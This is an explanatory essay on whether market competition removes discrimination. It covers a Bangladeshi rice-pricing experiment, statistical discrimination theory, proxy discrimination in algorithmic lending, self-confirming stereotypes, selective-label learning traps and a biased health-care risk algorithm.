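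In April 2018 the team announced a competition for the best rice, with a prize of about $25, nearly a third of a typical farmer's monthly income. They collected samples from 30 farmers and recruited 112 buyers, 81 local and 31 wholesale, as judges. Each buyer examined all 30 samples, scored the quality of each out of 10 and wrote down a price per kilogram. The score and the price counted equally towards the prize. The researchers displayed a supposed grower's name, assigned at random, beside each sample. Santal and Bengali surnames are easy to tell apart, so one buyer might think a sample came from a Santal farmer while the next thought it came from a Bengali farmer.

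The buyers rated the quality almost the same, at an average of 6.67 for rice with Santal names and 6.69 for rice with Bengali names. But local buyers quoted 36.43 taka for the Santal rice and 37.44 for the Bengali rice, a gap of 2.7%. Wholesalers quoted slightly more for the Santal rice, 39.53 taka compared with 39.25, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

To check whether wholesalers were less prejudiced than local buyers, the researchers returned in 2019 and gave 81 buyers 100 taka each to divide between two farmers, one with a Santal name and one with a Bengali name. The buyers could not keep any of the money. Local buyers gave the Santal farmer 36% on average and wholesalers gave 42%. Both groups favoured the farmer of their own ethnicity, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Siddique and colleagues conclude that competition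 stopped wholesalers from acting on a prejudice they shared with local buyers.

The names were randomly assigned but the level of competition was not, and wholesalers were richer and better educated than local buyers and knew less about Santal culture. The second experiment was too small to rule out a modest difference in prejudice. The first had enough wholesalers to reliably detect a gap of about 2.6%, so it could have missed a gap half that size. Buyers gave quotes without buying anything, although their quotes rose and fell with the shop prices of the same varieties.

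Another problem is that the local buyers' gap may not reflect dislike. Siddique and colleagues attribute it to dislike because the buyers rated the rice equally. The ratings show that buyers did not expect worse rice from Santal farmers, but buyers may have expected those farmers to accept less. In the researchers' own model, a local buyer offers the lowest price the farmer will take, and Santal farmers take less because they are used to bad treatment. The researchers acknowledge that the model would give the same results if no buyer disliked anyone. Paying Santal farmers less would then add to the buyer's profit, whereas Becker's employer gives up profit to discriminate.

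Software that set local buyers' prices to maximize profit might therefore keep the gap. Competition between wholesalers removes the gap whichever explanation is right, because a farmer who can sell to another wholesaler nearby doesn't have to accept a low offer. Similarly, racial gaps in US car loans are larger where lenders compete less.

### How far and how fast the gaps closed

| Study | Sample | Change in the gap | Time |
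|---|---|---|---|
| Black and Strahan | Full-time US workers, 1977–97 | Women's pay in banks rose by about 10% relative to men's | Not stated as a rate |
| Levine and colleagues | Black and white men in the US, 1976–2006 | About a third closed in high-bias states, no gain elsewhere | Five years |
| Black and Brainerd | Full-time workers in 63 US manufacturing industries | 3.4 points closed, mostly offset by other effects of trade | 17 years |
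| Hirata and Soares | Male employees in Brazil aged 20 to 60 | 18% closed for the average tariff cut | By 2000, with little change by 2010 |
| Siddique and colleagues | 112 rice buyers | 2.7% among local buyers, none detectable among wholesalers | A single comparison |

The gap disappears only in the rice experiment, which compares two kinds of market at one time and had the smallest gap to begin with. In the two studies of racial wage gaps, competition closed between a fifth and a third of the gap. The Brazilian estimate for 2010 is almost the same as the one for 2000, so the reform seems to have reduced the gap once, without a continuing decline. The American gains built up over a longer period as new companies kept forming. Workers kept losing pay through ten or twenty years of stronger competition, and these records give no reason to expect that waiting longer would remove the rest of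 the gap.

Some studies find no reduction in discrimination. Siddique and colleagues cite Li, Lang and Leong (2017), who found that price discrimination persisted in Singapore's sex trade despite competition. Hirata and Soares report that research on trade and the gender wage gap in countries such as India, Mexico and South Korea reaches conflicting conclusions. They also cite Jacob (2006), who found no robust effect of trade on discrimination against lower castes.

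### What a smaller gap can hide

The wage studies measure the whole pay gap that remains after accounting for education, age and similar characteristics. That gap can result from dislike of a group, mistaken beliefs about it, accurate predictions based on group membership, skills that the survey missed, and unequal bargaining power. Competition could reduce the effects of several of these at once. A new firm that judges black workers correctly will hire them away from an employer who underrates them, just as it would from one who dislikes them. Levine and colleagues come closest to isolating prejudice, because they find an effect only in high-bias states, but people in those states may also have held more mistaken beliefs.

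Competition can also change who has a job. Suppose a region has ten black workers, five earning $10 an hour and five earning $14, while white workers with the same schooling average $15, so the gap is $3. If import competition closes the firms that employed three of the $10 workers, the average for the remaining seven is $12.86 and the gap falls to $2.14, though nobody has had a raise. Hirata and Soares address this by studying men of prime working age and showing that employment responded similarly for both races. That makes a large distortion in the measured gap less likely, but equal job losses can still affect different kinds of workers within each race.

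The decision-makers in these studies were all people, and most of the evidence comes from employers who could afford to give up profit. Competition took away the money that paid for their discriminatory preferences. A profit-optimized model has no such preferences unless it copies people who had them. If it treats a group worse because group membership, or a proxy for it, accurately predicts costs, these events don't show how competition would affect that treatment.

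## Why accurate proxies survive competition

Accurate statistical discrimination saves a firm money by improving its guesses about people whom it cannot observe fully.

### The best guess about an applicant

In *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, Phelps (1972) described employers who have no distaste for black or female workers. He compared them with a traveller in a strange town who makes it a rule never to dine at his hotel. Although the hotel would sometimes have been the better choice, the rule makes sense if he thinks the hotel is worse at least half the time and learning about the restaurants would cost too much. Employers use skin colour and sex in the same way when it is expensive to learn about each applicant.

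Phelps turned this into a formula. Let q be an applicant's true skill and y her score on a test. The score equals her skill plus an error, y = q + u, where the error averages zero and is unrelated to skill. The employer sees the score, knows the average skill in her group, and wants the guess about q with the smallest average squared error. If he uses a straight-line rule, the best slope is the covariance of skill and score divided by the variance of the score. Since the error is unrelated to skill, the covariance is just Var(q), and the variance of the score is Var(q) + Var(u). The slope is therefore

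γ = Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(u))

This number is the reliability of the test, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in skill. The best line also has to predict average skill for someone with an average score, which gives

predicted skill = γ × score + (1 − γ) × group mean

When skill and test error are both normally distributed, as Phelps assumed, no other rule predicts skill better. γ is 1 for a perfect test, so the employer can ignore the group, and 0 for a worthless test, so he predicts the group's mean skill for every member.

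Suppose two applicants both score 80, the reliability is 0.5, and their groups average 70 and 60. The employer predicts a skill of 75 for the first (half of 80 plus half of 70) and 70 for the second, who would have needed a score of 90 to get a prediction of 75. The lower prediction is accurate on average, since people from the second group who score 80 have an average skill of 70. Half of the variation in scores is luck, and a score 20 points above the group's average usually contains more luck than a score 10 points above it. But a member of the second group whose true skill is 80 will, on average, get a prediction 5 points lower than an equally skilled member of the first.

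The gap between two people with the same score is (1 − γ) times the difference between the group means. If reliability were 0.9, the gap would be 1 point instead of 5.

The formula takes the difference in means as given. Phelps thought that an employer might believe in this difference because of his own experience with the two groups, or because he thought that black people and women grow up at a disadvantage due to hostility towards them. Employers' decisions can also produce such differences, which is a separate problem. Phelps did not claim to know how much discrimination was statistical.

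### Equally able groups and an unequal test

Two groups can have the same average skill and still be treated differently if the test is less reliable for one of them. Phelps mentioned this case briefly, but Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, thought it more realistic. They cited evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test, a US college entrance exam, predicted college grades less well for black students than for white students.

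Suppose both groups average 70 on a test with a reliability of 0.5 for group A and 0.2 for group B. A score of 90 then produces a prediction of 80 for a member of group A and 74 for a member of group B, while a score of 50 produces predictions of 60 and 66. High scorers in group B get lower predictions than group A members with the same scores, and low scorers get higher ones, but the average prediction is 70 in both groups. Aigner and Cain therefore argued that an employer who pays each worker her expected productivity does not discriminate against group B as a whole. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2023) shows that the averages are equal even without a normal distribution. As long as pay equals expected productivity, two groups with the same skills earn the same on average, however accurate the tests are.

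Two groups with the same average skill can have different average outcomes when the employer's decision is not proportional to the prediction, as in hiring, where an employer takes only people whose predicted skill meets a cutoff. If the cutoff is 75 and the test is less reliable for group B, an applicant from group A might need a score of 80 and one from group B a score of 95. If skill has a standard deviation of 10 points in each group, 24% of group A and only 13% of group B meet the cutoff, though 31% of each group have a true skill of 75 or more. With a cutoff of 65, which is below the average, the gap reverses, and 76% of group A and 87% of group B are hired. A less reliable test therefore hurts a group most in selective jobs and colleges.

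Aigner and Cain also considered an employer who dislikes uncertainty and lowers the predicted skill to allow for it. The variance of skill that the test leaves unexplained is Var(q) × (1 − γ), which is 50 for group A and 80 for group B. An employer who deducts 0.05 points for each unit of variance would take 2.5 points off every member of group A and 4 points off every member of group B. Aigner and Cain doubted that this explained much, because the pay gap between black and white workers with the same schooling, which they put at perhaps 10 to 30%, seemed too large to come from risk aversion. Big firms can spread the risk over many workers, and the least cautious employers would bid up group B's wages, just as the least prejudiced employers do in Becker's model.

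### Why a rival cannot profit by abstaining

In this theory, competition punishes employers who predict badly, though Aigner and Cain add that it cannot do so if all current and potential employers make the same error. It does not punish employers for using an accurate estimate. An employer who ignores an accurate estimate faces the same pressure as one whose estimate is wrong.

Suppose a loan market has two equally large groups of borrowers. Group A defaults 5% of the time and group B 10%, and funds cost lenders 3%. A lender that ignores the difference has an average default rate of 7.5%, so it must charge everyone 1.03/0.925 − 1, or 11.35%, to break even. At that rate, the $2.78 it earns per $100 lent to group A covers the $2.78 it loses per $100 lent to group B.

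A rival that looks at group membership can offer group A 9%, which earns the rival $0.55 per $100 lent and saves the borrowers more than two points. The first lender keeps only group B, still at 11.35%, and now loses $2.78 per $100 lent. It has to raise its rate to 14.44% or close. If it closes, no other lender will offer group B less than 14.44%. Competition among other lenders lowers group A's rate to 8.42%.

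Earlier, when a prejudiced lender overcharged group B, a rival could make money by offering group B a better deal. In this market group A is overcharged, so the rival profits by offering group A the better deal. A lender that refuses on principle to use the proxy attracts a riskier than average mix of customers, because group B's borrowers prefer its 11.35% rate to 14.44% elsewhere and group A's borrowers avoid it. The rival doesn't have to attract all of group A. If half of them leave, the default rate among the remaining borrowers rises to 8.33% and the break-even rate to 12.36%, which gives the other half a stronger reason to leave.

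The single rate can last if group A's borrowers rarely compare offers, so weak competition may protect the other group from a higher rate. A lender with outside money, such as a charity or a state bank, can also keep offering it until that money runs out. The remaining possibility is a rule that stops every lender from using group membership, which removes the rival's advantage if no lender can get the same information another way.

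### How a model rebuilds what it cannot see

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act is a rule of this kind. It forbids lenders from considering race, religion, age and some other characteristics when they set credit terms. But a model can recover part of the forbidden information from the remaining inputs.

Even a test score can serve as a proxy. In the example with group means of 70 and 60, suppose the groups are equally large, skill again has a standard deviation of 10 points within each, and the employer cannot see which group an applicant belongs to. A high score now suggests both that the applicant is skilled and that the applicant comes from the higher-scoring group, so the best weight on the score rises from 0.5 to 0.56.

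The effect grows with more inputs. Suppose that 80% of group A's borrowers live in the north of a city and 80% of group B's live in the south. Within each group, northerners and southerners default equally often, so an address predicts default only because it indicates the group. Northern borrowers default 6% of the time and southern borrowers 9%. A model that has only postcodes and repayment records will learn those two rates without any data on group membership. Now suppose the model also receives the shop where each borrower buys clothes. The shop splits the groups 80 to 20 in the same way, and within each group it is unrelated to the address. If lenders compete interest rates down to break-even, borrowers pay the following.

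| What every lender can see | Average rate, group A | Average rate, group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group membership | 8.4% | 14.4% | 6.0 |
| Postcode and shop | 9.8% | 13.0% | 3.2 |
| Shop only | 10.3% | 12.5% | 2.2 |
| None of these | 11.4% | 11.4% | 0 |

With both inputs, the model adds 2.2 points of predicted default for a southern address and 2.2 points for the shop that group B prefers. If a regulator bans postcodes and the lender retrains the model, the weight on the shop rises to 3 points, because the shop is the only remaining clue to the group. The ban narrows the gap between the groups by a third. Removing one proxy achieves less when the model has more of them. The proxies also raise the rates of some safer borrowers. When lenders can see only the shop, a member of group A who uses the one group B prefers pays 13.2%, although her own risk would justify 8.4%.

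Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, define proxy discrimination as the use of a neutral-looking input that harms a protected group and is useful to the firm at least partly because of its link with the group. They consider it almost inevitable when the law bars firms from using a trait that predicts the outcome and no permitted input provides the same information more directly. Removing the obvious proxies does little, because the software will find less intuitive ones that also correlate with the outcome. Prince (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a car insurer whose model uses purchases at a men's clothing store, which predict claims because they reveal the customer's gender.

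A firm may not know that this is happening. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer that asks its software only to predict future claims. The software charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which are genetic and greatly raise the risk of some cancers. It does so because many members have a family history of these cancers, so membership is a proxy for genetic information. Membership is probably not a proxy for race, even though most of the people who pay more are black. An input is a proxy for a protected attribute if it stops predicting the outcome when that attribute is added to the model. Membership would stop predicting claims in a model that included genetic risk. It would still predict them in a model that included race, if income and access to health care explain racial differences in life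 expectancy.

Many inputs are partly a proxy for a person's group and partly information about the person. In *Consumer Lending Discrimination in the Era of FinTech*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues describe a lender that cannot see an applicant's wealth but knows which high school she attended. The school helps predict her wealth and, where schools are segregated, her race. If the lender could see her wealth, the school would be less useful for predicting repayment, and it would add nothing if it predicted repayment only because it indicated wealth.

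In *Big Data and Discrimination*, Gillis and Spiess (2019) simulated a lender using mortgage applications made in Boston in 1990 and found that restricting the inputs often did little to reduce price differences between groups, and could increase them. The differences could grow if, for example, members of group B paid their rent more reliably than their credit scores would suggest. A lender that dropped rent records because they correlate with race would then predict a higher default rate for the group. Gillis and Spiess had to simulate defaults because they had no data on them, so their results show that this can happen but don't measure how often it does.

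### Machine learning in US mortgages

Fuster and colleagues used repayment records for about 10 million US mortgages made between 2009 and 2013. They compared the predictions of a traditional logit model, which adds up the separate effect of each input, with those of machine-learning methods such as a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The inputs included income, credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, but not race.

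In a summary for VoxEU, a website where economists explain their research, the researchers report that switching from the logit model to the random forest lowered the predicted risk of default for about 65% of white and Asian borrowers and about 50% of black and Hispanic borrowers. Both models learned from the same loans, so their average predictions should be similar. If most borrowers look somewhat safer under the random forest, a minority must look considerably riskier.

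The researchers then put the predictions into their model of two competing lenders, which sets each borrower's rate at the level where the lender breaks even. The differences in predicted risk carried over to interest rates, and machine learning widened rate disparities between and within racial groups. However, it narrowed disparities in who could get a mortgage, which benefited the disadvantaged groups. The model calculates the rates lenders would charge under perfect competition, which differ from the rates on the actual loans.

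A random forest could produce these results in two ways. It might reconstruct race from combinations of the permitted inputs, which Fuster and colleagues call triangulation. Or it might find real patterns of risk that the logit model is too rigid to represent. For example, a low credit score and a small deposit might together raise the risk of default much more than their separate effects imply. If that combination is more common among black borrowers, perhaps because of past injustice, they will pay more under the random forest even if race itself has no connection with default.

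To separate the effect of greater flexibility from that of reconstructing race, Fuster and colleagues moved from the old model to the new one in two steps. They first added race to the logit model, then replaced the logit model with a random forest that also had race as an input. If machine learning improved accuracy mainly by reconstructing race, adding race to the old model should have achieved most of the improvement. It achieved less than 10% on each of three measures of accuracy. Taking the steps in a different order changes the figures but not the conclusion that greater flexibility is the main cause of the improvement.

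The 10% figure concerns accuracy, and an input that improves overall accuracy only slightly could still change one group's rates substantially. However, the published version of the paper also attributes the changes in rates mainly to flexibility. A more serious limit is that the paper used a small set of inputs from ordinary mortgage files. A lender that also had data on shopping or social media would have more information from which to infer race, so the 10% figure may not apply to it.

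Flexibility matters for competition because a ban on proxies would not affect a model's flexibility. If one lender adopts the random forest and another keeps the logit model, the lender with the random forest can undercut its rival on every borrower whose risk the logit model overestimates. The rival is left with borrowers whose risk it underestimates, and loses money on them just as the lender at 11.35% did. Competition therefore spreads the more accurate model along with its unequal effects.

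### When better information shrinks the weight on the group

The same pressure can also help individuals in the disadvantaged group. In Phelps's formula the group mean has a weight of 1 − γ, so a firm that finds a more reliable test will rely less on it and will find good applicants whom its rivals undervalue.

Suppose group B's 10% default rate comes from two kinds of borrower. Four in five have a 5% chance of defaulting, the same as group A, and one in five has a 30% chance. Lenders who cannot tell them apart charge them all 14.44%. A lender with a check that identifies the safe borrowers could offer them a slightly lower rate and earn almost $5.72 per $100 lent. As other lenders adopted the check, the rate for these borrowers would fall towards 8.42% plus the cost of checking. Aigner and Cain similarly expected a large pay gap caused by unreliable hiring tests to create a market for better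 ones. They pointed out that test developers already wrote tests for foreign workers in the workers' own languages.

Whether a lender pays for the check depends on the size of the loan. Because only four in five applicants pass, the check is worth at most $4.58 per $100 requested, or about $46 on a $1,000 loan and $458 on a $10,000 loan. A check that costs $100 is therefore worthwhile only for the larger loan. The lender may also lose the gain from checking if rivals can see whom it approved, because they can offer those borrowers a slightly lower rate without paying for any checks.

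Sometimes the information that could replace a proxy does not exist. Many people in under-served groups have little credit history, and *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) concludes that more advanced prediction technology cannot make up for this lack of data. Governments may also remove information. In 2012 Chile required its credit bureaus to stop reporting past defaults for 2.8 million people, about a fifth of the adult population. *The Equilibrium Effects of Asymmetric Information* (Liberman, Neilson and colleagues, 2018) shows that in theory such a deletion could raise or lower total borrowing, depending on how much people with and without defaults want to borrow and what it costs to lend to them. A lender that can no longer see a person's defaults has to rely more on other information, which may include proxies for her group.

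In other cases a firm could get the information only by trying the person out. Onuchic describes a model by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici (2023) in which a firm has one position and two workers, and starts with the one who seems very slightly better. In research jobs, news about a worker is mostly good, such as a publication. If none arrives, the firm soon moves on to the other worker, and the two careers turn out much the same. In a job like flying a plane, news is mostly bad, such as an accident. The firm keeps the first pilot for as long as nothing goes wrong, and may never try the second. The firm does not lose by this, so a rival with the same information has no reason to behave differently.

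Firms also choose how closely to examine each applicant. Onuchic reports that when this takes effort, employers' choices about whom to examine closely can amplify an existing difference between groups. An employer who expects to reject most applicants from a group gains little by reading their applications carefully, and so may overlook exceptional applicants.

Cheap, accurate information removes the penalty on group B's safe borrowers but does not make the group's average rate equal to group A's. Lenders would need to charge 47% to break even on the one in five group B borrowers who default 30% of the time, and most would probably refuse them. If lenders did offer that rate, group B's average rate would rise from 14.4% to 16.2%, although four in five of its members would pay the same as group A.

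## Group gaps and prediction errors that rivals do not correct

Phelps took the difference in average skill between two groups as given and assumed that employers estimate it correctly. But employers can create such a difference, or believe in one that does not exist. A rival who notices either problem does not always gain by acting on it.

### Expectations that come true

Arrow's *The Theory of Discrimination* (1971) argued that employers can create a skill gap between groups by expecting one. Workers decide how much to invest in their skills before employers meet them. If employers expect little of a group, its members gain less from becoming skilled, so fewer do, and the employers turn out to be right. In Arrow's model, the group ends up with lower pay for the same work. Coate and Loury's *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993) applied the argument to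 job assignment instead of pay, because unequal pay for the same work openly breaks US law and is fairly easy to detect.

Suppose workers value a demanding job $10,000 more than an ordinary one, and the cost of learning to do it is spread evenly from $0 to $10,000 in both groups. Skilled workers pass the employer's test 40% of the time and get an unclear result 60% of the time. Unskilled workers fail 80% of the time and get an unclear result 20% of the time. The employer gains $10,000 by giving the job to a skilled worker and loses $30,000 by giving it to an unskilled one, so it gives the job to anyone with at least a 75% chance of being skilled. That includes everyone who passes and nobody who fails. When the result is unclear, the employer's decision depends on what share of the worker's group it believes is skilled.

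| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share that employers believe is skilled | 80% | 40% |
| Chance that a worker with an unclear result is skilled | 92% | 67% |
| Employers' decision on unclear results | Give the job | Refuse |
| A skilled worker's chance of the job | 100% | 40% |
| An unskilled worker's chance of the job | 20% | 0% |
| Value of becoming skilled | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| Share that becomes skilled | 80% | 40% |

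The last row matches the first in both columns, although the groups began with the same costs and took the same test. In general, let π be the share of a group that employers believe to be skilled. This belief determines the standard s(π) that they set, and the standard determines the benefit β(s) of acquiring the skill. If G(c) is the share of workers whose cost is at most c, a belief confirms itself when

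π = G(β(s(π)))

Coate and Loury prove that, if costs and test results vary smoothly, at least two beliefs above zero satisfy this equation whenever the job is valuable enough to workers, or employers gain enough from a skilled worker relative to what they lose on an unskilled one. Identical groups can then settle at different solutions. This is accurate statistical discrimination because the employers' beliefs are correct, but group identity "conveys information only because employers expect it to". An employer who attributed the gap to something inherent in group B would be wrong.

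The gap is also wasteful, since employers in the example earn $6,800 per worker from group A and $1,600 from group B. Even so, an employer who understood the mechanism would lose money by acting on it alone. Suppose it starts giving the job to group B workers with unclear results. Workers decide whether to acquire the skill before they know which employer they will meet, so one firm's policy does not affect their decision. For every 100 group B applicants, the firm hires 24 more skilled workers, gaining $240,000, and 12 more unskilled ones, losing $360,000. The policy breaks even only if a quarter of all employers adopt it together, because half of group B then finds the skill worth acquiring.

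An employer that hired a quarter of the workforce could therefore break the pattern by itself, whereas many small competitors could not. Coate and Loury make the related point that a firm whose workers acquire their skills after joining could test its beliefs by trying different promotion standards. They also acknowledge that their model omits some possible effects of competition, since every employer starts with the same belief and meets workers at random. If workers could choose where to apply, a firm that promised group B a fair chance might attract the people who had acquired the skill because of that promise.

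Interest rates can also make a lender's expectations about default come true, but a rival can correct this more easily. Suppose a borrower defaults 10% of the time if she pays 14.44% and 5% of the time if she pays 8.42%, because the higher rate makes the loan harder to repay. A lender breaks even at either rate. If her risk rises evenly between them, a lender who offers her 9% earns about $0.03 per $100, and competition then lowers her rate to 8.42%. The lender who cuts the rate benefits from the lower risk, whereas in Coate and Loury's model, the benefit of a fairer standard goes to whichever employers the newly skilled workers happen to meet.

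A government could make all employers change at once, and Coate and Loury ask whether a temporary rule would be enough. Their rule requires employers to give the demanding job to the same share of each group. In the example, 80% of both groups may become skilled, after which employers revise their beliefs and the rule is no longer needed. But if group B is a tenth of the workforce, employers may continue to doubt the group and meet the requirement by giving the job to three-quarters of its members who fail the test. An unskilled member then has an 80% chance of getting the job, so the skill is worth only $2,000 to her, and only 20% of the group acquire it. Employers' opinion of group B is then lower than before the rule, and still accurate.

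The rule also ties the two groups' outcomes together. Coate and Loury warn that the rule could lower employers' opinion of group A instead of raising their opinion of group B, which would leave both groups worse off. Without the rule, group A would lose nothing if group B did better, because employers set a separate standard for each group. Onuchic notes that this does not hold in a model by Moro and Norman (2004), where wages adjust and the favoured group can benefit from the other group's disadvantage.

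### Mistakes that nobody tests

Employers and lenders can also keep a false belief about a group because they don't see the outcomes of people they refuse, a problem called selective labels. Suppose 5% of group B would default, every lender believes the figure is 10%, and the law caps interest rates at 12%. At the cap, a lender expects to collect 0.90 × 112 = $100.80 on a $100 loan that costs it $103, a loss of $2.20. At the true default rate, it would collect 0.95 × 112 = $106.40 and earn $3.40. Since no lender lends to group B, none sees the repayments that would correct its estimate.

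Without the cap, lenders would charge group B 14.44%, and half as many borrowers would default as the lenders expected. Any lender that checked its records would see the mistake.

With the cap in place, a lender that suspected a mistake could make 400 trial loans of $1,000 each. Group B would default on about 20 of them if the suspicion is right and about 40 if the common belief is right, so the trial would usually show which is right. On average, the trial would earn $13,600 if the suspicion is right and lose $8,800 if the common belief is right. Any further profit would depend on the lender's rivals. If group B took out 10,000 such loans a year and the lender could keep its discovery secret for a year, it would earn another $340,000. The trial would then be worthwhile even if the lender thought there was only a 2.5% chance of a mistake. If rivals copied the lender at once and drove the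 rate down to 8.42%, the trial would be worthwhile only if the lender thought that chance was above 39%.

Rivals can copy the lender without its files, because they can see that it keeps lending to group B or look up the borrowers' repayment histories at a credit bureau. Each lender may therefore prefer to wait for another to pay for the test.

Lenders can sometimes learn about people they refused from loans those people got elsewhere. *How Costly is Noise?*, by Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson, measures the risk of rejected mortgage applicants by whether they defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. Among people who got mortgages, this measure was highly correlated with mortgage default. The measure is not available for people nobody lends to.

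### Learning from other firms' hires

Sharing records does not necessarily solve the problem. Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, modelled a market in which firms can see the results of all past hires and still misjudge a group. Firms arrive one at a time, each hire one person from a pool of candidates, and then leave the market. No firm is prejudiced. A candidate's skill is a weighted sum of visible characteristics, such as test scores, plus an unpredictable error. The weights are the same for both groups, but firms do not know this and estimate them separately for each group.

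If the first few minority hires happen to do badly, the estimate for their group is too low. Later firms then choose majority candidates, so there are no new records about minority hires to correct the estimate. Komiyama and Noda call a group perpetually underestimated if no firm hires from it again after an initial sampling period.

The risk of perpetual underestimation depends on the mix of candidates. When each firm sees one candidate from each group, the majority candidate is sometimes weak enough that the firm hires the underestimated one, which improves the estimate. Komiyama and Noda prove that the total loss from passing over better candidates then grows roughly with the square root of the number of firms, so the loss per hire shrinks towards zero. When each firm sees one minority candidate and many majority candidates, at least one of the majority candidates nearly always looks good,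 so firms rarely hire the minority candidate and the estimate may never improve. In a market of 1,000 firms, ten majority candidates per firm are enough for the proof that underestimation can persist, which assumes a single visible characteristic. As the market grows, the required number rises only with the logarithm of the number of firms, and the chance of perpetual underestimation falls very slowly, if at all.

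Komiyama and Noda also ran 4,000 simulations of 1,000 hires each, with two minority candidates in every pool. Perpetual underestimation was rare when the pool also contained two majority candidates, and it became more frequent when they raised that number to 10, 30 and 100.

The first of two remedies that Komiyama and Noda tried is a subsidy equal to the difference between a candidate's predicted skill and the highest skill plausible given the records. The subsidy is large for a group that firms know little about and shrinks as they hire more of its members. Komiyama and Noda prefer a version that stops once firms know enough to keep learning without it. In theory, the total cost of this version barely grows with the size of the market, and in their simulations it prevented perpetual underestimation.

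The second remedy is the Rooney Rule, named after the American football executive whose league required teams to interview minority candidates for senior jobs. In the model, each firm interviews two finalists and must include one from each group. The rule works well if interviews are informative, because an underestimated candidate then has a chance to impress. But when most candidates come from the majority, the second-best of them is often better than the best minority candidate, so a permanent rule often keeps a stronger candidate out of the final two. Ending the rule after 100 hires produced both smaller losses and fairer hiring than keeping it. Onuchic cites a different model, by Fershtman and Pavan (2020), in which such rules can backfire if firms judge minority candidates less accurately.

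Temporary help is more reliable here than in Coate and Loury's model because workers' skills do not depend on what employers expect of them. Other assumptions may exaggerate the problem. Each firm hires only once, so unlike a large employer, it gains nothing from information useful in later hiring. Underestimated workers also cannot offer to work for less. If they could, some would be hired, which would create the missing records, as a higher interest rate would in the loan example. The groups are also identical, so firms that ignored group membership would judge both correctly from majority hires alone. Komiyama and Noda have firms use separate estimates because, in real markets, a reference letter or a test score may mean different things for different groups.

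Onuchic describes several results as learning traps, in which employers learn too little about a group to discover its true quality. Two of them have empirical support. In a labour market experiment, Lepage (2022) found that employers formed biased beliefs from their experience with earlier workers. Benson and Lepage (2023) found signs that the same process among managers at a large US retailer disadvantaged minority workers. The retailer hires repeatedly and could profit from experimenting, but an individual manager may not see or share that profit.

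Online ratings can produce a similar trap. *Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets* (Che, Kim and Zhong, 2019) models a platform that rates sellers from two equally good groups by the same rule. Sellers' quality changes over time, and the platform can update a rating only after a sale. If buyers favour well-rated sellers from group 1, those sellers make more sales, so the platform is quicker to downgrade the ones who have become bad. Suppose a seller's quality switches between good and bad at a rate of 0.1 a month, and sales correct outdated ratings at a rate of 0.8 a month for well-rated sellers in group 1 and 0.2 in group 2. Then 90% of well-rated sellers in group 1 are good, compared with 75% in group 2. Buyers who prefer group 1 are therefore more likely to get a good seller, and their preference maintains the difference.

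No buyer gains by ignoring this difference, and a fair rating rule does not remove it. Che and colleagues find that the unequal outcome can arise when buyers and sellers find each other easily and ratings correct themselves at a moderate speed. Improvements in online markets could therefore create new discrimination.

### Thin credit files

Credit scores are one signal that works less well for some groups. Blattner and Nelson matched the credit reports of 50 million US consumers with mortgage and demographic records, and checked how well a widely used score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted default among mortgage applicants. Their main measure was the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. It was 7% to 9% lower for minority and low-income applicants than for others.

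Credit scores are less accurate for the minority, possibly because the scoring formula fits the majority better or because the minority's credit files contain less information. When Blattner and Nelson built separate models for each group, or gave the minority more weight, the difference in accuracy hardly changed. The contents of the files, such as how many loans they covered and for how long, explained about half of it. The rest was concentrated among people with no record of default.

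They then estimated a model of mortgage approval and found that the error in the score had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants. In Phelps's formula, if the score's reliability were 0.5 for the majority and true risk varied equally in both groups, its reliability would be only 0.17 for the minority. Giving both groups equally precise scores would remove up to half of the gap in approval rates. Almost half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would correct rejections that a more precise score would show to be mistakes. The model leaves out interest rates and markups, so it cannot show how much borrowers would save.

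A rival can't correct these prediction errors with better software, and it has little reason to correct them by lending. People whom lenders turn down have less in their credit files when they next apply, so unequal access to credit today produces unequal information later. Lending to someone with a thin file would help fill it, but the lender's competitors would see the improved file too.

Better information can widen the pay gap between groups when employers hold mistaken beliefs. Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2026), in *Misperception and Informativeness in Statistical Discrimination*, studied a competitive labour market in which every firm has the same mistaken belief about a group, so competition makes pay match that belief. Suppose half the workers in each of two groups are skilled and produce $100, while the others produce nothing. Firms believe that 10% of group A and 2% of group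 B are skilled, so with no other information they pay $10 and $2. If firms then get a test that 80% of skilled workers and 20% of unskilled workers pass, average pay rises to $16.70 in group A and $4.00 in group B, and the gap grows from $8 to $12.70. Both groups gain, but it takes more evidence to overcome firms' lower opinion of group B. Beliefs this far from the truth would be hard to sustain if firms tracked their workers' output, which the model does not allow.

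### Predicting the wrong outcome

Complete records do not help if they measure the wrong thing. US health systems use software to choose patients with complex illnesses for extra care. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites industry estimates that such tools assess about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer and colleagues audited one of them using the records of 49,618 primary care patients at an academic hospital, 6,079 of whom were Black. The software used medical spending as a measure of need. Because health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, it ranked the Black patients as needing less help.

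*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports that the software predicted spending equally well for both groups. Comparing its predictions with recorded spending would therefore have revealed nothing wrong. Both that paper and *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* report that removing the bias would have raised the share of Black patients among those chosen for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that Obermeyer and colleagues warned that they had studied only one algorithm at one medical centre. They later developed a fairer and more accurate version.

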